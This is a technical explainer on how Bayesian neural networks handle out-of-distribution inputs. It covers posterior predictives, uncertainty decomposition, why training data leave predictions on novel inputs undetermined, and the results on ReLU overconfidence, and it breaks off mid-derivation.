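# Bayesian neural networks on out-of-distribution inputs: what the posterior over weights does and does not determine

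## What a weight posterior is and what counts as a novel input

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The Bayesian network's prediction is an average over many weight settings, and settings that fit the training data well count for more. The spread among their separate predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Since the 1990s, researchers have hoped that this spread would widen on inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that a classifier of cats and dogs, given a photograph of a teapot, would report high uncertainty along with its label.

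### From a prior to a prediction

For example, a small classifier might take a photograph x and output the probability that it shows a cat, with the remaining probability assigned to "dog". The complete list of its weights, w, determines its output probabilities for every photograph. The training data D are n photographs x₁, …, xₙ with their labels y₁, …, yₙ.

The Bayesian treatment begins with a weight prior p(w), a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before looking at the data. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, uses one of the simplest choices, a Gaussian centred on zero with density proportional to exp(−α‖w‖²/2). Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets how strongly the prior favours small ones. Such a prior is usually broad, because nobody has much idea in advance what the weights ought to be. The likelihood then measures how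 well a given w fits the labels. It is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set:

p(D | w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the weight posterior. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of any useful size, so practical methods approximate the weight posterior. A single draw from the weight posterior, called a posterior sample, is one setting of all the weights and therefore defines one complete network.

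To predict the label of a new photograph x, the Bayesian recipe averages over all these networks. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws weight settings from the posterior, runs x through the network with each setting, and averages the output probabilities. The average needs no extra weighting because more probable settings already appear more often among the draws.

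Ordinary training keeps only one setting. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule, with the Gaussian prior above, gives

−log p(w | D) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (α/2)‖w‖² + constant

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which nearly every classifier minimises in training, and the squared term is the common weight decay penalty. Minimising the two together means searching for the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Bishop derives the same correspondence for regression, with squared error in place of cross-entropy.

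The MAP solution keeps only the most probable weight setting, even when another is almost as probable and gives the opposite prediction. Suppose that only three weight settings are possible, all equally probable before training, and that their likelihoods on the training labels are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.03. Dividing each by the total, 0.60, gives posterior probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If the three networks give probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.50 that a new photograph shows a cat, the MAP prediction is 0.95, but the posterior predictive is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.545. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) likewise criticizes maximum likelihood, which is the MAP procedure without the prior, for reducing the possible parameter values to a single point and treating that point as certain.

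### Noise and disagreement

A prediction near 0.5 can arise from two kinds of uncertainty, which Charnock and colleagues illustrate with dice. Someone briefly sees ten dice showing nine ones and a six. If the dice are fair, the chance of that result is about 0.000017 per cent. If each die lands on one 90 per cent of the time and on six otherwise, the chance is about 38 per cent. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which description of the world is right, such as whether the dice are loaded, and more evidence can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if the observer knew exactly how the dice were loaded, because they still could not predict the next throw. For a classifier, a photograph too blurred to show which animal it contains creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a shortage of training examples creates epistemic uncertainty.

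The usual way to put numbers on the two starts from entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for two classes entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 0.693 at an even split. The entropy of the posterior predictive divides exactly into two parts:

H[p(y | x, D)] = average of H[p(y | x, w)] over the weight posterior + I(y; w | x, D)

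The average on the right measures the entropy of the individual networks' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between label and weights, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is how much the label's entropy would fall, on average, if we learned the right weights.

Two networks sampled from the posterior might give one photograph probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 of being a cat. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.64 nats, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. If both networks output 0.5 for another photograph, the average is still 0.5, but each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The posterior predictive is the same for both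 photographs, even though the networks disagree only about the first. For this reason, Smith and Gal object to predictive entropy in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) and recommend mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information can also stay low when networks disagree. If the two networks output 0.6 and 0.4, they favour different animals, yet the mutual information is only 0.02 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report this as a standing criticism of the measure when individual predictions are diffuse. They also call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model and input features. A deeper limit is that a distribution over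 weights covers only the functions that the network can express, which D'Angelo and Henning (2021) acknowledge in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* before setting it aside. If none of those functions is right, the posterior samples may agree closely and all be wrong.

### Novel inputs, and how to score a detector

The support of the training distribution is the region of input space where that distribution puts probability. An out-of-distribution input, or novel input, is one that lies outside the support or is very unlikely under the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning use this description but stress that no universal mathematical definition exists.

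An input can depart from the training distribution through covariate shift, semantic shift, or both. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained only on images of sunny weather. A car in snow is a case of covariate shift because the distribution of inputs has changed but the correct label for each input has not, so the system should still label the car as a car. A deer is a case of semantic shift if no training class covers deer, and the system should reject the input. A deer in snow combines the two, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) accordingly treats them as separate axes along which a test set can vary. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), also distinguish near from far novel inputs. For a network trained on the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 image collection,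 photographs from its sister collection CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far, and the near inputs are harder to detect.

These examples involve two different tasks. Predicting well on a novel input means giving it the right label, which makes sense only if a right label exists. Detecting a novel input means flagging it as unfamiliar, whatever label the network gives it. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), researchers conventionally use covariate shift mostly to test prediction and semantic shift mostly to test detection. Success at one task does not imply success at the other, and the two can even conflict. A network that labels snowy cars correctly and confidently predicts well, but because it is confident, its uncertainty can't be used to detect the snow.

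Detecting novel inputs requires a score that should be higher for them than for familiar inputs, such as predictive entropy or mutual information. The standard measure of a score's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three novel inputs score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and three familiar ones score 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. The novel input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.1 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

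A table in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives examples from the lower end of the scale. With mutual information as the score, a single network has an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Mutual information measures disagreement between networks, so with only one network every input scores zero and every pair is a tie. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, reaches 0.658. Researchers prefer AUROC to some other measures because it does not depend on the proportion of test inputs that are novel. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric, does depend on it. The same uninformative single network gets 0.897 on that metric, which is what a constant score earns when about nine in ten test inputs are novel.

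A detector with a high AUROC can still make mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, used an approximate Bayesian method to compute its predictive entropy, and tested whether the entropy could distinguish digits from pictures of clothing, which is one of the easiest versions of the task. The AUROC was 0.97, yet some garments had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

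### Where the hope came from

The Bayesian treatment of neural networks took shape in the early 1990s. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) showed how to obtain error bars on both the weights and the outputs. In the same year, Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to neural networks in a technical report cited in his book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. This sampling method takes a lot of computation but converges to the true weight posterior if it runs for long enough. Bishop illustrated the Bayesian approach with a network of four hidden units and 30 noisy points from a sine curve. His error bars combine the variance from noise in the data with the variance from remaining uncertainty in the weights, and they widen where data points are scarce. He also wrote that Bayesian methods could avoid the usual overconfidence of classifiers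 in regions of sparse data.

Neal also studied what happens to the prior as a network grows. A weight prior and an architecture together imply a prior over functions: draw weights at random, and each draw is a random function from inputs to outputs. In 1994 he wrote a report on priors for infinite networks, and the line of work that followed showed that, under suitable weight priors, this distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, here the function's values at every possible input, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule then has an exact solution, with no sampling or approximation. If X stands for the training inputs, y for their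 targets, K for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs and I for the identity matrix, the function's value at a new input x has

mean = k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The posterior variance at x is the prior variance at x minus a reduction from the data. Under the popular squared-exponential (RBF) kernel, the covariance between two inputs shrinks toward zero as they move apart. The reduction therefore also shrinks toward zero far from the training inputs, and the uncertainty returns to its prior level. D'Angelo and Henning give this as a case where Bayesian uncertainty can be used to detect novel inputs.

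The methods of the 1990s required too much computation for large networks. Interest returned in the 2010s, as the timeline in Gillis and Trappenberg shows, with a run of less computationally demanding approximations to the weight posterior from 2011 onwards and deep ensembles in 2017. The old expectation that uncertainty should be high on novel inputs also returned. Gillis and Trappenberg write that these inputs are "precisely where epistemic uncertainty should be highest", and so count Bayesian networks among the methods for detecting them. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) defend Bayesian deep learning in *Position*. They likewise list out-of-distribution inputs among the situations in which a model can indicate low confidence, and propose passing such cases to a human expert.

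For that to work, as D'Angelo and Henning point out, posterior samples have to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones. Bayes' rule helps with agreement, because it lowers the probability of weight settings that get the training labels wrong, but it has no term that favors disagreement anywhere else. Yet the posterior predictive integral returns a number for every x, including the photograph of the teapot. What determines that number when x is far from all the training data, and does the spread among posterior samples there carry any information about whether x is novel?

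## Why training data leave predictions on novel inputs undetermined

A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs may later be given a photograph of a teapot. Training data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood, and each factor in the likelihood depends on the network's output for one training photograph. None of these factors includes the output for the teapot, so the data raise or lower the probability of a weight setting only through its outputs on cats and dogs.

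Suppose that two weight settings, w and w′, give the same output for every training photograph. Their likelihoods are equal, and cancel when we compare the two:

p(w | D) / p(w′ | D) = p(w) / p(w′)

Suppose two networks, with weights w and w′, make the same predictions on every training photograph. If w was twice as probable as w′ before training, it is still twice as probable afterwards, even if one network gives a teapot a 0.99 probability of being a cat and the other gives it 0.01. Further training photographs change this ratio only if the two networks' predictions differ on at least one of them.

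The labels can still affect the teapot's prediction indirectly. Write f_X for the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs and f* for its output on a new input. Then

p(f* | D) = ∫ p(f* | f_X) p(f_X | D) df_X

D'Angelo and Henning write out this factorization for Gaussian processes, but it holds for any prior over functions, because the training labels depend on the function only through f_X, its outputs on the training inputs. The factor p(f_X | D) depends on the labels and concentrates on outputs that fit them. The factor p(f* | f_X) does not depend on the labels. It describes how much the output at the new input varies, under the prior, among functions that share outputs on the training inputs. In a network, the same weights process images of cats and images of teapots, so restricting the outputs for cats also restricts the outputs for teapots. The strength of this restriction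 depends on the architecture and the weight prior (including any advantage that simple functions have from taking up more of the weight space).

The same formula applies to an ordinary test photograph of a cat that is not in the training set, but accumulating data affect the two cases differently. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, reserve "extrapolation" for inference outside the support. Inside the support, they point out, conventional assumptions such as smoothness are enough. Training points eventually fall arbitrarily close to any input there, and a smooth function cannot change much over a tiny distance. Outside the support, no training points ever fall, so inference is impossible without an additional assumption about how the function continues.

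### What "undefined" can mean

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior predictive distribution for every input, so its prediction for a novel input is not literally undefined. But "undefined" can also refer to the correct answer, the choice among functions that fit the data, or the notion of a novel input itself, and these are separate problems.

A novel input may have no correct label. Pfister and Bühlmann note that the data-generating process defines a conditional distribution of labels given inputs only on the support of the inputs. A network accepts a far larger set of inputs. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, a digit classifier can be given pictures of clothing, and no fact determines which digit label a shoe should get. To define a correct answer for such inputs, Pfister and Bühlmann introduce a Markov kernel, which here means a rule that assigns a distribution over labels to every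 possible input, including inputs that never occur. People apply such a rule to the snowy car without noticing, but there is no obvious rule for the teapot when the only labels are "cat" and "dog".

Even where a correct answer exists, many functions may fit the data equally well. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) observe in *Engression* that a linear function's values on the training support generally determine it everywhere, but that this is not guaranteed for nonlinear functions. They fitted three models to data from a cubic curve with inputs between −2 and 2. Beyond that range, linear regression continued in a straight line and a forest of decision trees stayed at a constant level. A network with 100 hidden neurons fitted the training range almost perfectly but behaved arbitrarily outside it. They also cite Dong and Ma's 2023 result that two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution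 of inputs and differ starkly on a wider one.

An assumption about the function can determine or limit its values outside the training data, but the resulting predictions can be wrong if the assumption is false. If a function repeats with period 1, its values between 0 and 1 determine all the rest. Pfister and Bühlmann propose a weaker assumption, that the function's slope is never more extreme outside the support of the training data than inside it. For example, if y = x³ is observed between −2 and 2, its slope in that range lies between 0 and 12, and its value at x = 2 is 8. The assumption therefore bounds the function at x = 4 between 8 and 8 + 2 × 12 = 32. The true value is 64 because the cubic keeps getting steeper, and no observation between −2 and 2 could have shown that the assumption was false.

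Data can, however, hold information about the function beyond the support if noise shifts the input before the function acts on it. With y = g(x + noise), a label recorded at x = 2 might be the value of g at 2.5. Shen and Meinshausen use this to extrapolate functions that always rise or always fall. Under the more common assumption, y = g(x) + noise, the labels depend on g only at inputs inside the support. The choice between the two noise models is itself an assumption.

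The boundary between familiar and novel inputs is also unclear. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution counts. They separate four meanings, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that progress on one may be mistaken for progress on all. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives an example in which image brightness changes gradually. At one brightness level, the classifier's accuracy has dropped by about 13 per cent but more than 80 per cent of its predictions are still correct, so whether those images count as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice.

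A threshold on probability density also fails to define which inputs are novel. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and a second set follows a much narrower Gaussian around the same centre. The second set has a higher average density under the familiar distribution than the familiar inputs do, even though it comes from a different distribution. D'Angelo and Henning mention the typical set from information theory, which avoids some of these difficulties, but a criterion based on it would have to judge groups of inputs rather than single ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports another definition, in which an input is novel if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it. Whether a photograph is novel would then depend on the network.

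### A linear model with an input that never varies

A model with two weights shows how little the data may determine, and every number in it is exact. Let

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. There are 100 training points. In all of them x₂ is 0, and the squares of the x₁ values sum to 100, so a typical x₁ has a size of about 1.

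For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the weight posterior is also Gaussian. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, give its covariance matrix Σ in an appendix:

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX / σ²

Here Σ₀ is the prior covariance, σ² is the noise variance, and X holds the training inputs, one per row. The matrices in this example are diagonal, so we can compute the inverse posterior variance of each weight separately. For w₁ it is 1 + 100 = 101, which gives a posterior variance of 1/101, or about 0.0099. For w₂ it is 1 + 0 = 1, so the posterior variance is still 1, the same as before training.

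The variance of the function's value at an input (x₁, x₂) is 0.0099x₁² + x₂². At (1, 3) this is about 9.01, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.0. If the designer had given w₂ a prior variance of 0.01 instead, the variance at (1, 3) would be 0.0099 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.0999, and the standard deviation would be about 0.32. Both models fit the same data equally well, but the first model's standard deviation at (1, 3) is almost ten times the second's.

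We cannot use the data to choose between these priors. A common way to compare priors is by the marginal likelihood p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. Since w₂ multiplies zero at every training point, it drops out of the likelihood, and p(D) is the same under both priors.

The table gives the function's standard deviation at three inputs. The last column uses a larger training set of 10,000 points, whose x₁ values have the same typical size as before, so their squares sum to 10,000.

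| Input (x₁, x₂) | 100 points, prior variance of w₂ = 1 | 100 points, prior variance of w₂ = 0.01 | 10,000 points, prior variance of w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (1, 3) | 3.00 | 0.32 | 3.00 |
| (30, 0) | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.30 |

A hundred times as much training data leaves the uncertainty at (1, 3) unchanged. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that such uncertainty should count as epistemic, because no amount of data from the training distribution would remove it. The input (30, 0) is also far from the training data, thirty times as far out as a typical point, but the extra data reduce the uncertainty there by a factor of ten. The model applies the same weight w₁ at x₁ = 1 and at x₁ = 30, so data near x₁ = 1 also reduce the uncertainty at x₁ = 30. This extrapolation is correct if the true relationship is linear, but it may be badly wrong if the relationship bends between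 the two values.

An input can be novel even if each of its features has a common value. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ in training. The input (1, −1) then never occurs, even if 1 and −1 are both common values of each feature. The data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ quite precisely but leave the distribution of the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged from the prior. With variances of 1 as before, the function's posterior standard deviation is about 0.10 at (1, 1) and about 1.41 at (1, −1).

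### The same gap in a neural network

Izmailov and colleagues prove that weights in the first layer of a neural network can keep their prior in the same way. Each neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of the input features, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black (value 0) in every image.

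Their Lemma 1 concerns a feature, such as a border pixel, that is zero in every training example. If the prior makes a weight attached to this feature independent of all the other weights in the network, that weight's posterior equals its prior. The MAP solution sets the weight to the mode of its prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian centred on zero.

The proof is short. The weight enters the network only as a product with its feature, and on the training data that product is always zero. The likelihood therefore does not depend on the weight. If u is this weight and v stands for all the others,

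p(u, v | D) = p(D | v) p(v) p(u) / p(D) = p(v | D) p(u)

Training changes the distribution of v and leaves p(u) as it was.

Proposition 2 extends this to any fixed linear relation among the features, c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀, that holds for all the training inputs. It assumes that the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero with the same variance α². For each neuron, one combination of weights and bias then keeps its prior:

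c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b ~ N(0, α²)

where the constants are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The MAP solution sets the same combination to zero.

To prove this, Izmailov and colleagues treat the bias as a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, then rotate the axes of the input space until one of them points in the direction along which the data never vary. If V is the rotation matrix, the weighted sums xW equal (xV)(VᵀW), so rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves every output unchanged. Rotation also leaves the prior unchanged, because the weights have independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with equal variances. In the new coordinates, one feature is zero throughout the training set, so Lemma 1 applies. The linear example with x₂ = x₁ is the case where the relation is x₁ − x₂ = 0.

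The prediction holds in practice even when the inputs are only nearly constant along a direction. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the weights of a fully connected network on MNIST. Along the principal components where the images vary least, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

At (1, 3) in the linear example, w₂ is as likely to be positive as negative, so its contributions cancel and the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. There, w₂ affects only the uncertainty. In a neural network, a nonlinear activation function prevents this cancellation. Suppose a single ReLU neuron receives a border pixel of value 3 through a weight w with a standard Gaussian distribution. Its output is 3w when w is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages about 1.2, while the MAP weight of zero gives an output of 0.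 A lit border pixel can therefore change the average prediction as well as the spread around it, which is how noise in an image can reduce a Bayesian network's accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues show that if one such pixel is bright enough, the class that a posterior sample predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image, except in samples whose top classes are nearly tied. The sample's weights determine the class instead, and the weights attached to the pixel are random draws from the prior. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which a Gaussian prior does not guarantee, and the pixel may need to be far brighter than any pixel in a real image.

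Convolutional networks, which apply one small filter across the whole image, mostly avoid the problem of black border pixels because no weight belongs to a single location. But if the pixels in every training patch satisfy the same linear relation, the data still leave a combination of the filter's weights undetermined. Weights deeper in a network can also be undetermined. If a hidden neuron outputs zero for all the training inputs, the weights leading out of it don't affect the fit, so they too keep their prior, given the weights of the earlier layers. The prediction for a novel input that activates the neuron then depends on those weights.

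These results identify particular weights that the data do not constrain. For a whole network there is usually no such list, but the choice of prior can matter just as much. D'Angelo and Henning ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a one-dimensional regression problem with two weight priors, one of which reduced the variance of the weights in proportion to the layer's width. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data differed greatly.

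### What concentrates as data accumulate

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior narrows around the true weights as data arrive. One condition is that the data be informative about every weight. They are not informative about w₂ in the linear example, or about any weight attached to a black border pixel in MNIST.

As the data accumulate, posterior samples give increasingly similar outputs at the training inputs, and at nearby inputs if the functions are smooth. Their weights may remain spread out, because quite different weights can produce the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged everywhere.

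The posterior over the weights can even widen as the predictions become more certain. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks to predict chemical properties of molecules. Only the final layer was Bayesian. The earlier layers were ordinary ones that turned each molecule into 64 numbers. As the share of the training data used rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the average posterior standard deviation of the final weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. These figures come from 30 training runs on one dataset, and five other molecular datasets showed the same pattern.

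The explanation lies in the formula for the prediction's variance. With independent weights and a negligible contribution from the bias, it is approximately

z₁²σ₁² + z₂²σ₂² + … + z₆₄²σ₆₄²

where σᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of the i-th weight. A large σᵢ does little harm if zᵢ is small. To take an invented example with two dimensions, let both standard deviations be 0.05 and let a molecule have z = (1, 1). The prediction's standard deviation is about 0.07. After more training, let the standard deviations be 0.02 and 0.20, which average 0.11, and let the molecule have z = (1.4, 0.1). The prediction's standard deviation is now about 0.03. The weights are more uncertain on average, but the molecule relies almost entirely on the one that is well determined.

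As the networks were trained on more data, their representations of molecules became concentrated in dimensions where the weights had low variance. When Choi and colleagues added penalties that disrupted this alignment, predictive uncertainty rose. This supports the explanation that the alignment lowers uncertainty, but the penalties also changed other properties of the representations, which could also have contributed to the rise.

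A wide weight posterior can still make predictions on a novel input more uncertain. In the invented example, a molecule with z = (0.1, 1.4) would have a predictive standard deviation of about 0.28, roughly eight times that of the familiar molecule under the same weight posterior. But if the earlier layers mapped another novel molecule to (1.4, 0.1), it would have the same predictive distribution as the familiar one.

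The finding does not contradict the classical theory, as Choi and colleagues stress. That theory concerns the exact posterior of a model fixed in advance, whereas their final layer has an approximate posterior that treats the weights as independent, and its input representation changes with the data. In the linear model with fixed features and noise variance, more data can never increase the posterior variance of a weight, because each training point adds a non-negative term to Σ⁻¹.

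### Equal fit and different predictions

Since Choi and colleagues' posterior is approximate, one might suspect that leftover uncertainty about functions is a side effect of approximation. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, avoid that problem by choosing a prior for which they can compute the posterior predictive exactly. They allow the inner weights of a network only a finite list of settings, Θ₁ to Θ_J, and give the final layer's weights a Gaussian prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the network is a linear model in its final weights, so its predictive distribution is an exact Gaussian. The full posterior predictive is a weighted sum of these Gaussians:

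p(y | x, D) = P(Θ₁ | D) p(y | x, D, Θ₁) + … + P(Θ_J | D) p(y | x, D, Θ_J)

The weight P(Θⱼ | D) is proportional to the prior probability of setting j times its marginal likelihood, which measures how well the network fits the labels after averaging over the final layer.

In their first experiment, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 settings of the inner weights from a Gaussian and examined two-layer ReLU networks of various sizes. The exact predictive distribution often had several separate peaks, each from inner weights that fitted the data comparably well. With ten input dimensions, up to 98 per cent of the settings contributed significantly. With more input dimensions, and about as many training points as hidden neurons, a single setting often dominated. Predictive variance also tended to shrink as the network and the training set grew together, but Fisher and Marzouk suspect that this may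 result from using a finite number of settings, since even 200,000 random draws can miss most of those that fit well.

They therefore constructed settings that fit the training data equally well. One method relies on ReLU neurons outputting zero for any negative input. If a neuron is inactive on a training point, its inner weights can change without affecting the fit there, as long as the neuron's input stays negative. Combining ten variants from each of three such methods produced 1,000 settings with the same marginal likelihood. The data therefore cannot alter their relative probabilities, yet the settings led to different predictions at test inputs. When the prior covered only settings of this kind, the predictive variance grew as the number of training points, the input dimension and the network's width increased in proportion.

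This prior is artificial, and the result does not show what would happen under a continuous Gaussian prior. Individually, the constructed weights look much like draws from a Gaussian prior, only slightly more spread out, but their correlations may be quite different.

Fisher and Marzouk drew the test inputs in these experiments from the same Gaussian distribution as the training inputs, so the test inputs were not novel. One of their cases has 70 training points in 100 dimensions, which leaves at least 30 directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Almost any new input from the same distribution has some component along those directions, so even an in-distribution prediction can depend on weights that the data have not constrained.

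## The case that disagreement among posterior samples reveals novel inputs

Training a network on photographs of cats and dogs leaves its output for a teapot largely undetermined. On one view this is an advantage, because networks that fit the photographs equally well will tend to give different outputs for the teapot, and averaging those outputs gives a less confident prediction.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that when ordinary training selects only one of the many networks that fit the data, "we lose uncertainty when the models disagree for a test point". Farther from the data, they write, "there are a greater variety of consistent solutions", so the spread of predictions widens. They regard the lost uncertainty as the fundamental reason that neural networks are overconfident.

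Wilson and Izmailov also say that averaging makes almost no difference when the posterior is sharply peaked and the predictions hardly vary across the peak. Two weight settings that define nearly the same function are redundant in the average, however far apart the weights are, so the argument depends on having a variety of functions. Wilson and Izmailov count deep ensembles as a form of Bayesian averaging because networks trained from separate starting points tend to differ more in their predictions than samples taken around a single solution.

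Papamarkou and colleagues extend the case to large language models. In January 2024 they gave two chatbots a standard text notation for sulfuric acid and asked whether "osmium tetroxide" was the compound's correct name. Both answered yes, Bing Chat with a stated confidence of 100 per cent and LLAMA-2-70B with 90 per cent. They present this as the kind of overconfidence that Bayesian methods could reduce, but they did not test a Bayesian version of either model. It is also unclear whether the question was unlike the training data, since sulfuric acid is a common chemical. *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, a 2026 position paper, recommends posterior sampling mainly for mid-sized to large networks, where storing many copies of the weights is practical, and concedes that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners.

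### Early demonstrations

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's neurons at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time. Each pass through the network then uses a different random selection, and they showed that these passes approximate a set of posterior samples. They criticized ordinary classifiers for producing "extrapolations with unjustified high confidence" far from the training data.

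"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) describes an experiment in which networks were trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used to predict values beyond the measured period. None of the networks continued the periodic pattern in the data. Far beyond that period, the ordinary network gave a single value that was plainly wrong. Predictions from repeated passes with dropout left on were also wrong on average, but they varied widely, which would have warned a user not to rely on them.

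The spread depended on the activation function. It kept growing with distance from the data in the ReLU network but stayed bounded in the tanh network, whose neurons' output levels off for large inputs. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to each activation function corresponding to a different Gaussian process kernel. Both networks were trained on the same measurements, so the measurements cannot explain the difference.

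A second demonstration used an image of the digit 1 rotated through twelve positions. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 dropout passes, the scores for competing digits overlapped in the middle positions, and the probability of the winning digit varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have returned "5" with near certainty.

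One could also train a network to output its own uncertainty, without any distribution over weights. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, compares the two approaches on a network that turns points in a plane into small pictures of digits. When the network had a second output for the variance, its values were sensible at the training points but lowest far from all of them. Variance computed from the spread over weights behaved better. Miani's explanation is that the network has to extrapolate its variance output too. The spread over weights also depends on extrapolation, but it is small only when many sampled networks, each extrapolating in its own way, agree.

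### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from the data

The clearest theorem supporting this view addresses an earlier negative result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin along almost any straight line.

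A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on each logit changes at a constant rate. One logit eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

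The proof assumes that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine normal training producing a network that breaks this condition. They add that dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, can't help because the margin still grows without limit. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

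### How a spread of weights limits the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what happens to this result if the weights have a Gaussian distribution. They considered two classes, for which a single logit a is enough and the probability of the first class is sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Suppose that, across posterior samples, the logit at some input is approximately Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The averaged probability is then

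∫ sigmoid(a) N(a | m, v) da

This integral has no exact formula, but the sigmoid closely resembles Φ(λa), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and λ² = π/8 makes the two curves equally steep at zero. Φ(λa) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z falls below λa. The integral therefore becomes the probability that Z − λa is negative. That difference is itself Gaussian, with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the probability is Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v)). Converting Φ back to a sigmoid gives

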